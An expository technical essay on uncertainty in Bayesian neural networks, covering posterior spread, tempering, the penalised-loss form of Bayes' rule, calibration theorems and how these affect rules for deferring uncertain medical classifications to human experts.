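# Bayesian neural network uncertainty as a regularised fit, and what that means for abstention rules

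## What Bayesian neural networks, calibration and abstention are

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed set of weights. Engineers can draw several sets of weights from the distribution and run the same input through the network with each set. They use the spread of the outputs to judge how far to trust the answer, and some systems withhold an answer when the spread is large.

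Screening for eye disease is a typical use. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, trained a Bayesian version of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. For each photograph, they drew ten networks and computed the variance of their outputs. Photographs with a variance above a threshold would go to a human expert, and the classifier would decide the rest. Accuracy on the remaining photographs rose as they lowered the threshold, so the variance helped identify wrong answers. But the variances were so small that controlling how many photographs went to the expert would have required adjusting the threshold in the fourth or fifth decimal place. A variance of 0.0001 means that the ten outputs typically lie about one percentage point from their average, yet the classifier, with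 nothing deferred, caught only 39% of the diseased eyes.

A number that small might measure how much the training data leave uncertain about this eye. It might also be a by-product of settings someone chose before training, in which case different settings would have given a different number, and different patients would have gone to the doctor.

### From prior to prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights w that the modeller fixes before seeing the training data D. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to those data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

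p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, which statisticians call the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior add up to one. To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the networks' outputs over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The mean of the ten outputs in the glaucoma study is a rough estimate of this integral.

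Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior but not which prior to start from. People have beliefs about the bias of a coin that can guide this choice, but nobody has such beliefs about a particular weight among the about 25 million in a ResNet50. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance for every weight, which Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) describe in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* as convenient but not neutral.

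No one can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, because the evidence is an integral over as many dimensions as there are weights and has no closed form. The posterior also often has many separate peaks. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family, most commonly the mean-field family, which treats every weight as independent of the others. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around a single good set of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough, but it takes too much computation for most users. Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation. It switches off random units of an ordinary network at prediction time and treats the repeated runs as posterior samples. Arbel and colleagues note that this changes the Bayesian model itself. With all these methods, the spread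 that a user sees reflects the approximation as well as the prior and the data.

### Spread and total uncertainty

Posterior spread is how much predictions differ across weights drawn from the posterior. The simplest measure is the variance of the outputs. The other common measure is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For a yes-or-no question, entropy ranges from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (a fair coin).

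Total uncertainty is a different quantity. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines it as the lowest expected loss that any answer can achieve under the posterior predictive. This is the entropy for logarithmic loss, the variance of the outcome for squared loss, and one minus the probability of the most likely label for a loss that counts errors. All of these depend only on the averaged prediction.

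Two networks are enough to separate the quantities. Suppose each outputs a probability that an eye is diseased.

| Outputs of the two networks | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Variance of the outputs | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Total uncertainty is at its maximum in every row, while the spread between the two networks ranges from zero to the largest possible. A rule that defers cases with high variance would therefore keep the eye in the top row for automatic diagnosis, even though the classifier can do no better than chance on it.

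*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) uses the law of total variance to give the same split in other units. The variance of the outcome is the average variance within networks plus the variance between their means. The total is 0.25 in all three rows, and in the middle row it is 0.21 plus 0.04.

Many authors call the within-network part "aleatoric", meaning noise in the data, and the between-network part "epistemic", meaning ignorance that more data would cure. The calculation does not always justify these labels. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, stress that mutual information, the between-network part, is a meaningful measure of ignorance only if the prior and likelihood are well specified. With real photographs the model is normally misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes the process that produced the data.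 Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, raise a more basic objection, that mutual information is not highest when the posterior represents knowing nothing. The usual way to represent knowing nothing is a posterior that treats every probability of disease between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and its mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. The posterior in the bottom row of the table, which has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1, has the maximum of one bit.

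### Three things called calibrated

A model has predictive calibration if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. For example, of all the eyes to which it gives a 0.7 probability of disease, seven in ten should be diseased. Anyone with enough labelled cases can check this, and the check is the same however the probabilities were produced.

A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior probability for some quantity. Its coverage is how often, over repeated datasets, an interval built the same way contains the true value, and this is not guaranteed to be 95%. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer by the mean of the sampled probabilities minus one standard deviation. The paper justifies this score as a cautious lower bound because, under a Gaussian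 approximation, the posterior probability that the true class probability lies above it is roughly 84%. This does not guarantee that the true class probability would lie above the bound in 84% of repetitions, which is hard to check because a labelled example includes the correct answer but not its true probability.

A person's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, are coherent when they obey the rules of probability and the person revises them by Bayes' rule. The classic arguments for doing so go back to Richard Cox and Leonard Savage. Coherent beliefs need not match the facts. As Bickford Smith and colleagues put it, acting optimally on one's beliefs "says nothing at all about how well our beliefs match reality". A gambler who starts out nearly certain that a fair coin favours heads can apply Bayes' rule correctly for a hundred tosses and still forecast badly. Conversely, a lookup table of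 past frequencies may be well calibrated, though nobody supposes it has beliefs.

The phrase "calibrated belief" runs two of these together. It asks for probabilities that somebody could coherently hold and that also match frequencies.

### Abstention, risk and coverage

A system abstains when it withholds an answer, and it defers when it also passes the case to someone else, such as a doctor. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces this old idea to C. K. Chow's "reject option", which formalised the trade-off between errors and abstentions. One modern approach trains a classifier with "defer" as an extra class. The approach in the glaucoma example instead uses two separate parts, an abstention score for each input and a threshold to compare it with.

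Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, which is unrelated to the coverage of credible sets. Risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if the uncertainty score is informative, also lowers risk. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning*, graded 412 breast-cancer tissue samples and got 80.8% right (333 right, 79 wrong). Their dropout-based rule then rejected about 30.4% of the wrong grades and 7.2% of the right ones, or roughly 24 of each. Coverage fell to 88%, and risk fell from 19% to 15%. Rejecting 48 samples at random would have removed only about nine errors, so the score helped, although half of the grades it rejected were correct.

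Three summary measures recur in the literature. Coverage at risk is the largest share of inputs that a system can answer while its error rate on them stays under a stated limit. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Expected calibration error measures predictive calibration. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

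expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

A model's calibration error does not determine how well it does on the abstention measures. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, an example that Wieczorek and colleagues give in general form, is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention. Any threshold up to 0.8 accepts every answer, with 20% errors, and any higher threshold accepts none. A second model has the same overall accuracy, but is 100% confident and always right on 60% of inputs, and 50% confident and right half the time on the rest. A third model differs from the second only in reporting 60% confidence where the second reports 100%. With a threshold of 0.6, both accept only the inputs they always get right, although only the second is well calibrated.

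| Model | Expected calibration error | Coverage at 5% risk | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% confident | 0 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 100% or 50% confident | 0 | 60% | 0.05 |
| 60% or 50% confident | 0.24 | 60% | 0.05 |

When the threshold can be chosen freely, abstention depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a badly calibrated model abstains exactly as well as a calibrated one that ranks inputs in the same order. The values themselves matter when someone takes the threshold at face value, for instance by answering whenever confidence exceeds 95% and expecting at most 5% errors. A model that only reports confidences of 60% or 50% would never answer under that rule.

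### Three operations called temperature

Practitioners often adjust a posterior before using it, and they use the word "temperature" for different adjustments.

The likelihood weight, τ, is the power to which the likelihood alone is raised:

p(w) × p(D | w)^τ

With τ = 2, each training example counts as if it had appeared twice. The posterior temperature, T, acts on the whole posterior, prior included:

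[p(w) × p(D | w)]^(1/T)

Values of T below 1 sharpen the posterior and make it "cold". Setting τ or T to 1 gives back Bayes' rule.

The likelihood weight τ and the posterior temperature T are not interchangeable, as an example with one unknown number shows. Suppose the number has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement of it, with noise variance 1, gives 2. The ordinary posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Setting τ = 4 gives the measurement four times the weight of the prior, which moves the mean to 1.6 and cuts the variance to 0.2. Setting T = 1/4 cuts the variance to 0.125 but leaves the mean, and so the prediction, at 1.

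Papers published within weeks of each other define "temperature" differently. Cheng and colleagues apply it to the whole posterior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, apply it only to the likelihood. Their temperature equals 1/τ as τ is used here, but their paper uses the letter τ for an unrelated constant. A result about "temperature 0.1" is therefore hard to interpret without checking which formula the paper uses.

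Post-hoc temperature scaling divides the raw scores behind a trained classifier's output probabilities by a constant, chosen to improve calibration on held-out data. It leaves the posterior unchanged. With two classes, dividing by 2 turns an output of 0.8 into 0.67. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence in the two-class case, so a freely chosen abstention threshold can do no better than before. With thousands of possible answers, the ranking can shift a little, and Wieczorek and colleagues found that scaling improved abstention only slightly.

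### Two questions in one

The doubt about the glaucoma variances rests on the fact that Bayes' rule can be written as an optimisation problem, in which the posterior minimises expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. One might conclude that the spread is just the output of a regularised fit, tuned by τ, T and the prior, and not really a belief.

That conclusion combines two claims. The first is that the optimisation form itself rules out belief. This is a matter of mathematics and interpretation, and if it holds for a ResNet50, it must also hold for a coin with an unknown bias, where few people would accept it. The second is that the spread of real networks depends on choices of loss, weighting, prior and approximation that break calibration. Establishing this requires theorems about misspecification and measurements on trained networks, because no mathematical identity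 can show it. The second claim could be true even if the first is false.

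## Bayes' rule as the minimum of a penalised loss

The optimisation form of Bayes' rule compares the posterior with every other distribution that one could place on the weights. Call such a distribution q, and write E_q for an average over weights drawn from it. Its score has two parts. One is the expected loss, E_q[−log p(D | w)], which is low when q favours weights that gave the training data a high probability. The other is a penalty for moving away from the prior, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

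KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)]

The divergence is zero when q equals the prior and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because exchanging q and p changes its value. The theorem is that the sum

F(q) = E_q[−log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p)

is lowest when q is the posterior, and that no other distribution does as well.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, prove this in a few lines, adapting a proof from *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013). Both parts of F are averages over q, so one can merge them:

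F(q) = E_q[log (q(w) / (p(w) p(D | w)))]

By Bayes' rule, p(w) p(D | w) equals p(w | D) p(D). Substituting gives

F(q) = KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) − log p(D)

The evidence p(D) does not depend on q, so minimising the loss only requires minimising the divergence from q to the posterior. This divergence is zero when q is the posterior. The proof assumes only that the evidence is finite and positive.

A bag of coins gives a check with numbers. Half the coins are fair and half have two heads. Someone draws a coin, tosses it twice and gets two heads. A fair coin does this with probability 1/4 and a two-headed coin with probability 1, so Bayes' rule gives an 80% probability that the coin has two heads. To get the answer by minimising F instead, let q put probability x on "two-headed". The expected loss is then (1 − x) log 4, because the two-headed coin has a loss of log 1 = 0. With natural logarithms:

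| Probability x on "two-headed" | Expected loss | Divergence from the prior | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.416 | 0.082 | 0.498 |
| 0.8 (the posterior) | 0.277 | 0.193 | 0.470 |
| 0.9 | 0.139 | 0.368 | 0.507 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The minimum is at 0.8, and its value, 0.470, is −log 0.625, where 0.625 is the overall probability of two heads from this bag. Minimising the expected loss alone would give x = 1, which is certainty. In general, without the penalty, the minimiser puts all its probability on the best-fitting parameter value. For this reason Knoblauch (2019), in *Frequentist Consistency of Generalized Variational Inference*, calls the divergence the "uncertainty quantifier".

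### Free energy and efficient information processing

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, split the penalty in a way that brings F closer to ordinary network training. Suppose the prior is proportional to exp(−R(w)), and write H(q) = E_q[−log q(w)] for the entropy of q, which is larger the more spread out q is. Then, up to a constant,

F(q) = E_q[−log p(D | w) + R(w)] − H(q)

The expression in square brackets is the loss plus a regulariser, which engineers minimise when they train a network to find a single set of weights. For a Gaussian prior, the regulariser is a penalty on squared weights. The Bayesian version averages the expression over q and subtracts the entropy of q. If q puts all its probability on a single set of weights, its entropy is minus infinity, so it cannot be the minimiser.

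Physicists call energy minus temperature times entropy a free energy, and F has this form with a temperature of 1. Multiplying the entropy by T instead of 1 makes the minimiser the posterior at temperature T. Keeping the temperature at 1 and multiplying the negative log-likelihood by τ gives the posterior with likelihood weight τ.

Knoblauch and colleagues trace the theorem to two 1975 works. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied how to project a distribution onto a convex set of distributions by minimising this divergence, and established when a minimiser exists and what characterises it. Donsker and Varadhan published their version the same year. Zellner (1988) reintroduced the result to statisticians in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*.

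Zellner interpreted the prior and the likelihood as the information that goes into an inference, and the distribution q and the evidence p(D) as the information that comes out. If each is measured by its average logarithm under q, output minus input is F(q) + log p(D), which the proof above shows is the divergence from q to the posterior. Bayes' rule makes this difference zero, so Zellner called it "100% efficient". In the coin example, the answer 0.9 makes the output 0.037 larger than the input, as though something besides the two heads had been observed.

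The result depends on the measures of information that Zellner chose. Bissiri and colleagues note that José Bernardo objected in the published discussion that the information in log probabilities and in log-likelihoods may not be compatible. Efficiency does not protect against bad inputs either. The gambler who began nearly certain that a fair coin favours heads also processed that mistaken prior with perfect efficiency.

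### Changing the parts

The proof still holds if −log p(D | w) is replaced with any other loss. The minimiser is then the prior multiplied by exp(−loss), rescaled to add up to one. Bissiri and colleagues built their generalised posterior on this result. For example, one can learn about a median by using the absolute error as the loss, without specifying a distribution for the data.

They applied the idea to the survival of 918 colon-cancer patients, looking for links with 15,608 genetic measurements. A standard Bayesian analysis would have required them to model the baseline death rate over time, which did not interest them. They avoided this by using a loss that depends only on the order in which events occurred.

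An analyst who is free to choose the loss must also choose its weight. A log-likelihood has a natural scale, but an absolute error is a hundred times larger in centimetres than in metres, and with the same weight the larger number gives a much sharper posterior. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set the weight. The analyst can decide how many observations the prior is worth, or equate the average sizes of the two penalties before seeing data. The analyst can also choose the weight that makes posterior intervals agree with frequentist confidence intervals, in which case the calibration comes from outside the formula.

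The choice of weight matters a good deal. In a second application, Bissiri and colleagues grouped sixteen southern US states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. Two settings of their procedure gave weights of 0.0012 and 0.0036, which they describe as "quite stable", and they used the lower one. But tripling the weight cubes the odds that the data give between any two groupings, so odds of 10 to 1 at the lower weight become 1,000 to 1 at the higher.

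Knoblauch and colleagues go further and allow changes to the divergence and to the set of distributions over which one minimises. Many existing methods then become special cases:

| Method | Loss | Penalty | Permitted distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Negative log-likelihood | Kullback-Leibler | All |
| Bayes' rule with a likelihood weight | τ × negative log-likelihood | Kullback-Leibler | All |
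| Generalised posterior | Any | Kullback-Leibler | All |
| Standard variational inference | Negative log-likelihood | Kullback-Leibler | A simple family |
| Generalised variational inference | Any | Any divergence | A simple family |

They propose a new loss when the likelihood is wrong, a new divergence when the prior is poor, and a restricted family of distributions when computation is limited. In one of their examples, the task is to detect boundaries between layers of rock from measurements taken while drilling a well. Under the usual log-likelihood, an outlier has more influence the more extreme it is, and the standard method reported boundaries that did not exist. Using a loss that limits the influence of outliers changed the posterior for the same readings and removed the false boundaries.

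### How a Gaussian fit gets its spread

For large networks, the permitted family is usually Gaussian, and the minimisation then gives an explicit formula for the spread. Near its lowest point, the regularised loss as a function of one weight w is roughly a parabola, ½a(w − c)², where a is its curvature. If w has mean m and variance v under q, the average of this parabola is ½a[(m − c)² + v], and the entropy of q is ½ log v plus a constant. Minimising ½av − ½ log v over v gives v = 1/a, so the spread is narrower when the loss curves more sharply. Khan and Rue derive the general version, which uses the curvature averaged over q.

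Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, put this to work in an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). They trained networks of up to 773 million weights with it, at nearly the same cost as the standard optimiser AdamW. It is also the optimiser behind the abstention system of Wieczorek and colleagues. IVON uses the mean-field family, and gives each weight the variance

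v = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

- **h** is a running estimate of the curvature of the average loss per training example, as this one weight varies.
- **λ** is the weight on the data. Its usual value is N, the number of training examples, which makes λh the curvature of the total loss.
- **δ** is the weight decay, a setting from ordinary training that controls how strongly the optimiser pulls weights towards zero. The product λδ is the precision of the prior, or one divided by its variance.

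With a million training examples and δ = 0.0001, the prior precision is 100, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight that has no effect on the loss has h = 0 and keeps this standard deviation. A weight with h = 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Quadrupling λ would halve both standard deviations, even though the data contain no information about the first weight.

In the terms used here, the λ in Shen and colleagues' objective sets the posterior temperature, with T = N/λ. It looks like a likelihood weight because it multiplies only the loss, but their algorithm fixes δ rather than the precision of the prior, so raising λ tightens the prior in the same proportion. The earlier example with a single measurement shows this. With λ, h and δ all equal to 1, the formula gives the ordinary posterior variance of 0.5. Raising λ to 4 gives 0.125, the value for T = 1/4. Getting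 0.2, the value for τ = 4, would also require cutting δ to 1/4 to keep the prior unchanged.

Shen and colleagues set λ to N except when fine-tuning on small datasets, and they mention that other values can help with misspecification. The choice of λ directly affects abstention. When the spread is small, quadrupling λ after training would roughly halve the standard deviation that Wieczorek and colleagues subtract from each answer's confidence, even if the images and mean weights stayed the same.

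### Whether a minimiser can be a belief

The bag of coins shows that a posterior can minimise a penalised loss and still be a belief. Suppose someone repeats the draw many times and keeps only the cases where both tosses landed heads. Four in five of those coins will be two-headed. So 0.8 is the frequency of two-headed coins in those cases, the probability a well-informed person should hold, and the minimiser of F. More generally, according to Knoblauch and colleagues, the posterior is ordinary conditioning on the data if the prior contains the modeller's best judgement, the likelihood includes the true process, and computation is unlimited.

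Being a minimiser is a very weak property, because every distribution minimises the divergence from itself, as Knoblauch and colleagues observe of the posterior. They consider F more informative because one can write it down without already knowing the posterior. Researchers in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a learned distribution on new data, reach the same exponential formula for a different reason, by minimising such a bound. Bissiri and colleagues comment that this does not justify treating the result as an updated belief. The formula can be read either as an updated belief or as the minimiser of an error bound.

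A better reason to doubt that a network's posterior is anyone's belief is that researchers don't believe the prior that goes into it. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that the usual Gaussian prior implies that one setting of the weights is the most plausible and that all the weights are independent. Researchers know that many settings work equally well, and that good values in one layer depend on the values in the layer before. They use the prior as a regulariser. This objection applies equally to someone who multiplies the prior by the likelihood instead of minimising F.

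Bissiri and colleagues argue that the minimiser of a loss can represent beliefs. They treat reporting a belief as a decision, and say it would be irrational to report one distribution when another has a lower expected loss under the true process. The belief is about which parameter value would have the lowest average loss on unlimited data. That value is defined even when every setting of the model is wrong, but it is not yet a probability that a particular eye is diseased.

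Their other ground is coherence, which here means that updating on one observation and then on another must give the same result as updating on both together. This is a narrower requirement than obeying all the rules of probability. Bayes' rule meets it: the probability that the coin is two-headed is 2/3 after one head and 4/5 after the next, the same as after updating on both heads at once. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only the Kullback-Leibler penalty passes this test. The same penalty fails if its direction is reversed, so that it runs from the prior to q. The probability is then about 78% if the two heads are entered separately and 76% if they are entered together.

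Knoblauch and colleagues also call their outputs beliefs, but they drop the requirement of coherence, which they think is desirable only when the prior is sound and computation is unlimited. They rely on three axioms. A posterior must minimise some combination of expected loss and divergence from the prior; adding a constant to either must not change the result; and a real difference in the data or the loss must change it. Of the four arithmetic operations, only addition combines the two terms in a way that satisfies the axioms. These are reasonable rules for designing a method, but none of them concerns how often anything turns out to be true, so "belief" here is little more than a name for the output.

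*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* sets a more demanding standard. According to this 2018 paper, a person who uses a generalised posterior must be prepared to offer bets at the odds it gives, and for that the weight on the loss must be properly calibrated against the prior. The coins show what happens when it is not:

| Likelihood weight τ | Probability of "two-headed" after two heads | Actual frequency |
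|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% |

Each of the three probabilities exactly minimises its own version of F, and each is coherent in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues, because updating on the heads separately or together gives the same probability. But someone who trusted the 94% would pay up to 94 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the coin has two heads, and at that price would lose 14 pence per ticket on average. Any choice of loss and weight gives a posterior that minimises a function of this form, so having this form is no evidence that a posterior is calibrated.

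Knoblauch proves that, under mild conditions, generalised variational posteriors concentrate on the parameter value with the lowest expected loss as the data grow, even when the model is misspecified. In simulations, how quickly they concentrated depended on the choice of divergence. Two methods can therefore agree in the limit and still give posteriors with different spreads on a finite dataset.

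Evidence that an actual network's probabilities are reliable has to come from observed outcomes. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, place Bayesian neural networks with approximate inference among the methods that depend on empirical validation and heuristic calibration. Shen and colleagues tested calibration on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks drawn from IVON's posterior gave an expected calibration error of 0.022, compared with 0.035 for the mean weights alone and 0.066 for a network trained with AdamW. Although the posterior's spread came from a regularised fit with a chosen λ and δ, averaging over it brought the stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies.

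## When a posterior's probabilities match frequencies

In the coin example, the posterior matched the frequencies because the coins really came from the bag that the prior described. The same is true of any model. Suppose someone draws weights w from the prior, generates training data D from the likelihood with those weights, and then generates the label y of one more input x in the same way. A second person sees only D and x, computes the exact posterior predictive, and reports the probability a that y = 1. Within this set-up, Bayes' rule is ordinary conditioning, so

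a = P(y = 1 | D, x)

Now let them repeat the whole exercise many times, with new weights each time, and collect the repetitions in which the report was 0.7. In every one of these, y = 1 had probability 0.7 given what the second person saw, so it happens in 70% of them:

P(y = 1 | a = 0.7) = E[P(y = 1 | D, x) | a = 0.7] = 0.7

The argument also works for credible sets. Given any D, a 95% set contains w with probability 0.95, so it contains w in 95% of the repetitions. The proof holds for any model size and any amount of data, but it requires that the weights come from the same prior that the second person uses. If only a tenth of the coins in the bag had two heads, a forecaster who assumed half would report 80% after two flips landed heads, but only 31% of the coins that gave that result would be two-headed.

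The average in this theorem runs over the prior. Each repetition starts with new weights, and so with a new relationship between inputs and labels, whereas a hospital works in one world where that relationship is fixed. The earlier example of a single measurement, with a variance of 1 for both the prior and the noise, shows how much this matters. The 95% credible interval is half the measurement plus or minus 1.39. If the number stays fixed and only the measurement is repeated, the coverage of the interval depends on the number:

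| True number | How often the 95% interval contains it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 41% |

Averaged over the prior, the coverage is exactly 95%. But if the true number is 3, the interval misses it in more than half of repeated measurements. The prior gives numbers at least this far from zero a probability of only 0.3%, so they hardly affect the average.

### What a coherent forecaster must expect

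In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a forecaster who sees a single sequence of outcomes. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, then learns whether it rained. Someone else picks a test set of days by any rule that uses only information available when the forecast is made. The rule might select days with a forecast near 30%, or days that follow a wet day. Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster must be certain that, if the test set grows without limit, the gap between the average forecast and the proportion of wet days over those days will shrink to zero.

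The proof uses the forecast errors, where each error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each error has an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand. Dividing the error on test day k by k and keeping a running total gives a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. Its variance is at most π²/24, or about 0.41, because a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4 and the sum of 1/k² is π²/6. A martingale with bounded variance converges, so the average error tends to zero.

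Dawid thought this result was a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster states a median temperature for each day, and over many years 80% of the temperatures turn out higher. Under the forecaster's own distribution, this is as unlikely as a fair coin landing heads on 80% of thousands of tosses. Yet the forecaster cannot coherently use this record to correct later forecasts, because each forecast was already supposed to take the past into account. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and Dawid was reluctant to accept a theory that gives probability zero to something that could easily happen.

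In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. Kadane argued that coherence is a mild requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. No finite record can contradict a statement about a limit, and the forecaster has in principle already specified how to respond to every possible record. Kadane also pointed out that nobody could actually write down a distribution that does this, because it would mean anticipating every future discovery in meteorology.

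Dawid had left open whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can be. For any prior, there could be a climate in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast, being 80% whenever the forecast is 30% and 30% whenever it is 70%. The example is contrived, but it shows that no prior can guarantee calibration without some assumption about the world.

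The theorem also relies on feedback. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed the known results and concluded that forecasters who learn every previous outcome always expect to be calibrated, while those without feedback expect it only under further conditions. In the bag of coins example, the probability of heads on the next toss after two heads is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the forecaster has to give a probability for each of the next thousand tosses without seeing any of them, the coherent answer is 0.9 every time. But the proportion of heads will be 1 if the coin has two heads and about 0.5 if it is fair, so the forecaster knows it won't be close to 0.9. A classifier whose posterior stays fixed after training is in a similar position, because its predictions for all later patients depend on the same uncertain weights.

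### Judging belief and calibration separately

Some subjectivists, who take probabilities to express a person's beliefs, reject the standard by which Dawid's forecaster fails. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that limiting frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event, and proposes a definition under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This removes the conflict but makes calibration useless to a clinic, since even Kadane's believer in odd-numbered rain would count as well calibrated.

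Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, keep the usual definition and accept that coherent beliefs can be miscalibrated if they are misinformed. They also show that a rule that depends only on the stated probability cannot repair such beliefs. If exactly one of four outcomes must happen and someone gives each a probability of 25%, a rule that turns every 25% into 20% would make the total 80%. The rule must leave 25% unchanged to keep the total at 100%, and similar reasoning applies to every other fraction. A rule that also depends on the event can still work. For example, a forecaster who predicts rain too often can change 80% to 70% for rain, as long as 20% becomes 30% for no rain.

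We therefore need separate evidence that a probability expresses a rational belief and that it is calibrated. Dawid noted that the conflict is harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users trust it only while it seems to be working. They can recalibrate or replace it when its predictions go wrong. The same is true of a Bayesian neural network, although its recalibrated output is no longer simply the result of updating a prior by Bayes' rule.

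Overall calibration is also a weak test. In another of Dawid's examples, the forecaster assumes that days are independent and has a uniform prior over the chance of rain, so after r wet days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). These forecasts are calibrated in the long run whenever the frequency of rain converges, even if the days are not independent. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of days that follow a wet day. The forecast approaches 50%, which is right overall but far too low for days after rain. Similarly, a classifier can be calibrated over all patients but miscalibrated for older ones.

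### When no setting of the model is right

If the true process is one of those in the model and the prior doesn't exclude it, under mild conditions the forecasts become calibrated in fact as well as in expectation. If the model is misspecified, the posterior still concentrates around the parameter value with the lowest expected loss, but its width may be wrong.

Write ℓ(θ, z) for the loss of parameter θ on one observation z, and θ* for the best-fitting value. Two properties of the loss at θ* determine the widths:

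J = E[∂²ℓ/∂θ²], the average curvature

K = Var[∂ℓ/∂θ], the variance of the slope

J is large when the expected loss rises steeply on either side of θ*. K is large when individual observations pull θ in very different directions. With n observations and a likelihood weight τ, the total loss has a curvature of about nτJ. The parabola argument that gave IVON its variances then gives

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (nτJ)

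How much the estimate really varies from one dataset to another is a separate matter. The estimate is the value at which the average slope over the data is zero. Near θ*, the average slope is roughly a straight line with gradient J. The estimate therefore misses θ* by the average slope at θ* divided by J. The average slope has variance K/n, so

variance of the estimate ≈ K / (nJ²)

With several parameters, J and K are matrices and this becomes J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because K lies between two copies of J⁻¹. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, J equals K, and the posterior with τ = 1 has the right width. J and K generally differ when the model is misspecified.

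Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models*, give an example with one parameter. The data are counts that equal 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Their mean is 1 and their variance is 2. The analyst fits a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean θ. Apart from a constant, the loss for a count x is θ − x log θ, with slope 1 − x/θ and curvature x/θ². At the best-fitting value, θ* = 1, the slope is 1 − x and the curvature is x, so J = E[x] = 1 and K = Var(1 − x) = 2. The posterior variance is therefore 1/n, but the variance of the estimate is 2/n. With 200 observations, the posterior standard deviation is 0.07, while the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.10.

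As a result, the 95% credible interval contains θ* only about 83% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both variances shrink at the same rate. Changing τ does:

| Likelihood weight τ | Posterior variance | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4/n | 99.4% |
| 1/2 | 2/n | 95% |
| 1 | 1/n | 83% |
| 2 | 1/(2n) | 67% |
| 4 | 1/(4n) | 51% |

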